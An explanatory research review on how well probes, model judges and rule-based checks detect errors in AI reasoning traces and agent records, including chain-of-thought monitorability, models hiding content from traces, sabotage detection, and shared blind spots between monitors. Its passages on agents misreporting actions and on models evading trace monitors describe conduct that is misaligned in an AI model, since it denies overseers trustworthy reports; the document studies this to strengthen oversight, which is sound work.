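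The most serious limit for error detection is that the measure tracks only the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is £13, but a model settles on £3 at once, writes several lines of argument and answers £3. The probability of 13 stays low and 13 never appears in the text, so every step matches and the trace scores 100%. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how right answers form but very little about wrong ones. All nine models are also open and small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for leading models.

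### Errors that a model corrects without saying so

A silent correction leaves only part of the evidence in the text. Suppose a trace calculates the money Ana keeps as 96 − 10 = 76, but its last line, 99 − 86 = 13, uses the correct value of 86. A monitor can find the wrong line, but the text doesn't show why the value changed. The model may have detected the error without mentioning it, or it may never have relied on the written 76.

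In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced errors into reasoning traces to see how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B would respond. They took correct traces for short word problems, changed one number that the answer depended on, cut the trace there and had the model continue. In one example, an altered trace about three spiders gives 3 × 8 as 22. A model might carry the error through and answer 22, write "Oops, I made a mistake!" and redo the calculation, or give a total of 24 legs without mentioning the error, which is a silent correction. The researchers sorted the responses by hand because they couldn't get a model to do it accurately.

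GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when the altered number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. People also find absurd results easier to catch than plausible ones. The larger error made GPT-4's corrections easier to see, since it announced more of them and made fewer silently, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 mainly made more silent corrections. Replacing ten letters in the earlier text with random characters, as a hint that the trace might contain mistakes, had a similar effect.

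Telling the models to notice and fix any mistakes had only a small effect on the number of recoveries, and no detectable effect for Llama 3. However, it led all three models to announce more of their corrections, and silent corrections generally became rarer. Developers may therefore be able to make corrections more visible by adding a line to the prompt, though nobody seems to have repeated the test with current models.

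These experiments used planted errors, so they don't show how often models silently correct their own errors. Li and colleagues' later work used natural traces, but it doesn't settle the question either. Their detector for silent correction fires on any mismatch followed by a match, and in their sample it never fired without another detector firing too. Probes may not help predict recoveries either, since Goel and colleagues' probes were barely able to identify which planted errors would make the final answer wrong.

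A monitor that flags the line with 76 correctly detects an error in that step, but the final answer is still correct, and an operator who rejects it because of the flag would discard a correct answer.

### Mistakes that show before the first written step

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of error before a model had written anything. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from statements about its classrooms. Each problem defined up to 28 quantities in terms of one another. The training solutions included only the quantities needed to answer the question, and the models learned to calculate only those.

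The researchers trained probes to predict which quantities were necessary, using the activations at the end of the question. They then tested the models on problems with an unfamiliar structure, where the models sometimes reached the right answer but calculated something they didn't need. Across all the quantities in these problems, the probes were right 89.6% to 98.5% of the time. For the unneeded quantities that a model went on to calculate, they were right only 16.5% to 49.2% of the time, depending on the set-up. In most of these cases, the activations already marked the quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step.

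In the stall problem, this would be like predicting that a trace will work out the average price of a box. The step would be unnecessary but harmless, and any reader could see it once it was written, so the probe only gives earlier warning.

Wrong answers came instead from the models trying to calculate quantities before they had the values they needed, and probes often marked those quantities as ready when they weren't. But these probes read the activations between sentences, so an error late in a solution might be detectable only after the model had written the earlier steps. The evidence that errors can be detected before the model writes anything comes mainly from unnecessary steps in correct solutions, and also from very small models solving artificial problems. Ye and colleagues observed similar errors in GPT-4's output but had no access to its activations.

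Later work has studied larger models and more natural questions. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Boppana and others, which found that a trace can continue after the model's internal answer has stopped changing, especially on easier tasks. On some harder tasks, the internal answer changed partway through the trace. Whether a monitor could identify the final answer early therefore depends on how hard the problem is for that model.

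### Reading the computation instead of the text

A probe reads activations at particular points. Zhao and colleagues instead based their error classifier on a map of how the activations influence one another. Their method has four stages:

1. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute that does roughly the same job using a small number of features at a time. Some features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication.
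2. For each written step, they trace which words and features had the most influence on the model's output and connect them in a graph.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

The signs of error turned out to differ between kinds of problem. This table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test material:

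| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Best simpler method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

On subjects it wasn't trained on, the classifier usually did worse than the best simpler method, and in two cases it did worse than chance. So an operator would need labelled errors from each kind of work the model does. Even then, false alarms could make the tool unusable. To catch 95% of the faulty steps in word problems, the classifier trained on word problems had to flag about 80% of the sound ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the graphs of most faulty steps look much like those of sound steps, which helps explain the false alarms.

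The graphs can also help locate the cause of an error. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the study, had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two repairs are too few to establish a general method, but they are evidence that the features helped to cause the errors.

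This work is also hard to apply to errors that leave no mark, because all the labels came from the written steps. A program checked the logic and arithmetic, and a larger model judged the word problems, with people reviewing a substantial share of its labels. If a step read correctly, it counted as sound, whatever the model had done internally. The study therefore tested only whether errors visible in the text also appear in the computation, and left open whether the tool can find errors that are absent from the text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for routine monitoring, and they didn't try it on a reasoning model.

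### Evidence in the text that model monitors miss

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing methods that go beyond reading a trace. Most of them involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effects of an intervention, or estimating how typical or varied its answers are. The researchers chose tasks on which a monitor using GPT-5.2 did badly when the test material differed from the material used to set it up. The results therefore don't measure how often model monitors fail in general.

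For most of the tasks, the score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. The researchers cut its traces at various points and had the model continue from each point 50 times. They kept a case only if at least 45 continuations stopped after 20 to 60 tokens or at least 45 ran for more than 200. In half of the test cases, the model was about to stop. In the harder version of the test, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt, and did worse than chance. Three kinds of probe, trained on subjects other than the maths puzzles in the test, had AUROCs above 0.90.

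GPT-5.2 may have done badly because these traces often look finished when they aren't. In one, Qwen gets 16 as the answer to a counting problem about ice cream, then checks it 13 times without changing it. Anyone can see the repetition, but it is much harder to tell which check will be the last.

The researchers also tried a simple classifier based on how often each word appears in the trace. On average, it beat GPT-5.2 on the seven main tasks when the test material was unfamiliar. The classifier had no access to the activations, so at least some of the evidence must have been in the text, in a form GPT-5.2 didn't use. So if a monitor misses an error, that is only weak evidence that the error left no mark in the text.

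The probes and the word-count classifier did better than the model monitors on six of the nine tasks. But most methods of every kind were close to chance at recognising atypical answers. The evidence may be too subtle for them, or there may be none. Ivanova and colleagues tried only one monitor model with a few prompts, and they don't claim that no model could do these tasks. The tasks also don't test error detection, since a model that is about to stop reasoning hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

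### When the answer needs the written steps

Some problems take more computation than a model can do between one token and the next. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication. Because the trace is part of the computation in these cases, an error in it is likely to affect the answer, and a monitor can get useful information by reading it. Replacing random steps in Li and colleagues' traces lowered accuracy, so at least some of the steps affected the answer.

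*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives an idea of which problems these are for a recent OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to answer at once, without planning or checking. It correctly answered 97% of the grade-school maths questions, but only 35% of the logic puzzles, 31% of the sudoku questions, 24% of the crossword questions and 15% of the questions about KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle. If it does well on those puzzles when it can write out its reasoning, most of the improvement must depend on the writing.

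Text can also help a model without carrying any information. In the same tests, the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition maths questions. This raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%, probably because the model can do more computation while processing the extra tokens. An improvement from writing a long trace therefore does not establish that the model used the trace's content.

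Li and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Writing out the reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where the text and the activations agreed least (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and question set). ProsQA accounted for much of this correlation, which was not statistically significant when calculated from ranks instead of raw scores.

The evidence that traces are informative about misbehaviour is stronger. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons briefly, although the smaller model costs more to run. In one of the GPT-6 Astra tests, the model monitored another AI agent for sabotage. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when it had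 the agent's reasoning and actions, and 54% when it had only the actions. Unintended errors may be harder to find this way. An agent may write down a plan to do something forbidden, but a model that misreads a price without detecting the mistake won't mention it in the trace.

### More problems solved without writing

The share of work that models can do without writing out their reasoning grew quickly in 2026. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure this ability as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon without a trace was about three minutes, and such time horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

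GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to the later estimate. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 20 would have taken nearly three years. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours, with no useful upper bound. The scores on the real benchmarks are more certain. Accuracy without a trace rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra on competition maths, and from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning.

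UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarises its tests of models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor and colleagues say that some of the properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The post on Astra's time horizon cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, so the exact figure is uncertain. AISI also found that recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their traces when instructed to.

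These figures are for tasks that models get right only half the time. At 80% reliability, Astra's horizon was only about 60 to 90 seconds. It got about 200 of the 897 competition maths questions wrong, with no steps for anyone to inspect. A monitor could catch such errors only by solving the problem itself, checking the answer in some other way or using the model's activations. Astra may make fewer errors when it is free to write, but nobody has published a count of how many of the remaining errors occur in steps it leaves unwritten.

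Some of the change seems to come from general progress in building models. The November study by OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when the base model, before any training as an assistant, has a lower perplexity, which means it predicts text better. Developers normally try to reduce perplexity. Some changes of architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. This design passes activations through the same layers several times, which would give the model more computation for each token it writes. OpenAI's researchers caution that reasoning without a trace is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

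The traces that models do write also show signs of change. The 2025 OpenAI paper found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. But The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's model card for Astra describes a decrease in monitorability, with shorter traces that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. That finding again concerns misbehaviour, but shorter traces also give a monitor fewer steps in which to find an honest mistake.

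Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its output, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output). The method needs no monitor and no labelled errors. It improved monitoring in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and in other models it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. However, a trace that states the answer early is also very informative about the output, so rewarding mutual information alone would not guarantee that the trace includes the steps where the model went wrong.

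## How do monitors compare across error types, and does a second model catch what the first misses?

Detection rates for omissions in clinical notes and for leaps in olympiad proofs come from different texts and different monitors, so we can't use them to tell which type of error is harder to catch. To find out, researchers have to test the same monitors on several types of error in similar material.

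### Mixed errors in long traces

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect errors in DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models. The traces cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, about 16 on average, and people with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors. The researchers sorted the errors into 23 types within 8 broad categories, such as misunderstandings of the question and miscalculations.

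GPT-4 Turbo, the best model judge, flagged 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of its flags were correct. Every model in that comparison is now obsolete, but the differences between error types may persist in newer models. Most judges did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had F1 scores of 36% and 23% respectively. The students in Allwood's study likewise caught a larger share of their execution errors than of their faulty solution methods.

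Scores on such a test depend heavily on the prompt. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) relabelled 13 DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence, including errors the model later corrected, which the original labels leave out. GPT-5 found 65.8% of the faulty sentences when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, but only 4.1% with a lightly adapted version of DeltaBench's own prompt, which was written for whole sections. Even with the better prompt, fewer than half of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

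### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor can detect that a solution is faulty and still point to the wrong step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gave six models wrong solutions to maths problems and asked them to find the first faulty step. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o chose the right step 54.5% of the time, and 63.6% of the time when it was also given a correct solution. On harder problems, the correct solution raised its accuracy only from 39.3% to 43.7%. Random guessing would score 18.3% on the grade-school set and 9.5% on the harder one.

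The task was difficult partly because the correct solution often used a different method from the faulty one. When GPT-4o first rewrote the correct solution to follow the faulty one's approach, accuracy on the harder problems rose to 49.4%. A model's ability to solve a problem was almost unrelated to its ability to find the error in someone else's attempt.

The models also misplaced errors differently depending on the type. For miscalculations and wrong unit conversions, their guesses were as likely to be early as late. They placed misunderstandings of the question much later than the actual step, and missing or extra quantities slightly earlier.

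In the stall trace that uses Ben's price for Ana's boxes, a monitor might place the error too late, on the last line. The subtraction there is correct, so a reader might dismiss the flag. A monitor that reports a binding error should therefore quote the part of the question that the trace contradicts, so that the reader can check the error even if the step number is wrong.

Newer models still have trouble locating errors. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models label the steps of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares seven models at finding the critical step in failed agent runs, and counts a guess as right if it is up to three steps early. All seven averaged between 40% and 44%, but GLM-5.1's accuracy ranged from 12.8% on one set of tasks to 73.8% on another, so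 accuracy depended far more on the tasks than on the model.

### Errors in agent records

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 records of agents searching for information or fixing software, in which expert annotators marked 841 errors. The strictest score, joint accuracy, is the share of errors for which a monitor gives both the right place and the right category. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the search tasks and 5.0% on the software tasks. Many records were too long for some models to read.

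Nearly all of these models had an F1 score of zero on context-handling failures, in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. They did better on invented statements, which are visible in the text, with scores from 0.14 to 0.59.

Using a better procedure helped more than using a newer model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of running GPT-5.6 Sol on TRAIL. With the benchmark's original method, where the model reads the whole record and lists the errors, joint accuracy was 22% on the search tasks and 4% on the software tasks. With the paper's own system, SAURON, it was 44% and 10%.

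In SAURON, one model call requests short extracts from the record and proposes claims about them, such as "the lookup returned $200". A separate check compares each claim with the extract it cites, and the system accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. This cost about twice as much as the single reading. The separate check resembles the fresh reading of the request that worked well for Babu and Indukuri's agents, because the checker is given the claim and its source but not the reasoning behind it.

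### Eight kinds of clinical fault

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) has the clearest comparison of error types. Ghafouri took records of AI agents handling simulated patient files, checked that each was sound, and made copies with one planted fault each. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged the sound and faulty records separately.

Ghafouri's main measure, discrimination, is the detection rate on the faulty records minus the false-alarm rate on the matching sound ones. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the sound records and scored about 0. With the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and the data it retrieved, they scored 0.75.

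This table gives detection rates with the whole record. The last column is for a program that applies fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory check before certain orders.

| Planted fault | Faulty records | Single judge, average | Majority of judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
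| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges' discrimination was 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and 0.45 to 0.74 for the other four faults, which included skipped checks. The judges flagged 95% of the records with a skipped check, but since their discrimination on that fault was at most 0.74, they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching records without a fault.

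Misreported values had the lowest score, 0.45, which contradicts the prediction that skipped steps would be the hardest errors to catch. The setting probably made skipped steps easier to notice. Unlike a trace about the market stall, an agent's record lists every request it made. If a judge has the information that an order requires a laboratory result, it can check the list for a request for that result.

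The agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to detect. Discrimination on this fault was 0.18 higher without the reasoning, perhaps because reasoning that repeats a wrong value makes the answer look consistent. Some judges also passed records after finding the error. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the patient's file. A monitor that had to report every mismatch and let a person decide which were serious would have caught those nine.

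The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the faults were planted in short, simulated tasks and the judges were smaller than the leading models. The comparison between error types is fairer than most because the same judges assessed all the error types.

### How much two monitors can catch

Woods found that control-room crews needed an outsider to catch a wrong diagnosis. A second model can serve as that outsider only if it catches errors the first one misses.

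Suppose two monitors each catch 60% of errors, and an operator acts on a flag from either. If their misses are independent, the second monitor misses 40% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second monitor catches no additional errors and together they still miss 40%.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, a share b of errors is invisible to every monitor, and each monitor independently catches a share c of the rest. The share that k monitors miss is then

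b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵏ.

If b is 0.25 and c is 0.8, one monitor catches 60% of all errors, as before. Two monitors catch 72%, and ten catch only 75%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this kind of limit a blind-spot ceiling. False alarms have no such ceiling, so if each monitor independently flags 10% of sound traces, two monitors together flag 19% and ten flag 65%.

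### Do different models make the same errors?

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* describes a small test of whether models can correct one another. Three reasoning models each attempted 15 competition problems (45 attempts) and then checked one another's solutions (90 cross-checks). In eight of the 11 errors, the model ran out of space before it finished. In two, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. Majority voting corrected none of the 11.

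With only two errors of that kind, the 95% confidence interval for their share is 2% to 52%. If the researchers counted each failed attempt as one error, the two errors are a single case of two models making the same faulty step. The test shows that models can share a faulty step but gives almost no evidence of how often they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

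Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option will attract any reader. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing two strong models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges. A judge that works out its own answer will approve a wrong answer if it has made the same error, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A monitor that looks for omissions by solving the problem again may likewise miss an omission because it has made the same one.

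Dependence between judges' errors can be measured and partly corrected. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports shared blind spots within and between six families of models. Giving less weight to judges whose errors resembled those of the others made a three-model panel more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### Trying a second reviewer

Models seem to be especially poor at checking their own work. In a 2025 study by Tsui, cited in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from another source. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. This result is weaker evidence because the traces may have differed in difficulty.

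Tsui's result suggests that a model could review its own work as an outsider would if it didn't know where the work came from. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this and also tried different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude's F1 was only 1.5 percentage points higher when it reviewed them in a new session than in the session that produced them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

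A second review added more when a different model did it. A single review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Both models missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96, so the two models missed the same errors more often than expected by chance.

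GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit also depended on the type of error. In single reviews, Claude caught 48% of factual errors and GPT-5.4 caught 58%. For missing functions, the rates were 19% and 21%, although only GPT-5.4 had the original request in those reviews.

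The main result in Song's comparison uses Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, although another run found only 29. A program matched each review to the list of planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords. Most of Claude's reviews in the best run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

A second model can also recheck only the first one's flags. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes such a system for agents that operate phone apps. The second stage raised the share of correct flags from 87.2% to 90.8% and left the detection rate essentially unchanged. It could hardly have raised the detection rate, because it looked only at steps that the first stage had already flagged.

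In Ghafouri's study, combining all six model judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. Majority voting made misreported values harder to catch, because the judges that noticed them were often outvoted. Adding the rule-based program helped much more. It caught every skipped check but missed every wrong code, and the majority of judges caught all the wrong codes. Together, the program and the majority caught 97% of the faults. If their misses were independent, they would have caught about 96% (1 − 0.29 × 0.13).

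### What one overall figure hides

The majority of Ghafouri's judges caught 87% of all faults but only 35% of misreported values. If they had caught none of the misreported values, their overall rate would still have been about 81%. A buyer comparing monitors with overall rates of 87% and 81% would probably not guess that the second misses every misreported value.

Sanayei and colleagues found a more extreme case. They planted 13 kinds of fault in agents' records, with 49 examples of each and a sound version of every record. A judge called Autorubric scored 0.71 overall on the same measure Ghafouri used when it could read the full record. On faults where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state of the data, it scored −0.94, so it must have flagged at least 94% of the sound versions and at most 6% of the faulty ones. SAURON, which compares the claims with the data, scored 0.90 on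 the same faults.

A monitor's overall detection rate can also change because the mix of errors changes, even if the monitor stays the same. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that swapped values and skipped steps rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of models' first errors as arithmetic procedures grew longer. If a monitor caught 30% of those errors and 90% of all others, its overall rate would fall from about 77% to 68%.

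The existing step-checking benchmarks mostly don't provide the figures needed to avoid these problems. ProcessBench and the newer Hard2Verify can show whether a monitor finds the first faulty step, as *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) explains. Hard2Verify contains 200 proofs by leading models, but according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), its labels mark each step only as correct or incorrect. A more useful benchmark would report several things separately:

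- The detection rate for each type, with the number of cases. The majority of Ghafouri's judges caught all 18 dose errors, but a monitor that misses 15% of such errors would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.
- The false-alarm rate for each type, measured on sound versions of the same traces. An F1 score can conceal differences between monitors. In *CodeTracer* (2026), three models had F1 scores of 46% to 48%, but Claude Sonnet 4 found the most faulty steps and GPT-5 had the highest share of correct flags.
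- The accuracy of the location, compared with a simple guess. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), always choosing the first step would locate 68.1% of first errors. On TRAIL's search tasks, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always choosing the middle step was right 10% of the time, while a GPT-4o judge never found the exact step.
- The errors that every monitor missed, listed by type. Separate detection rates can't show whether two monitors miss the same errors, and an operator needs to know this before paying for a second one.
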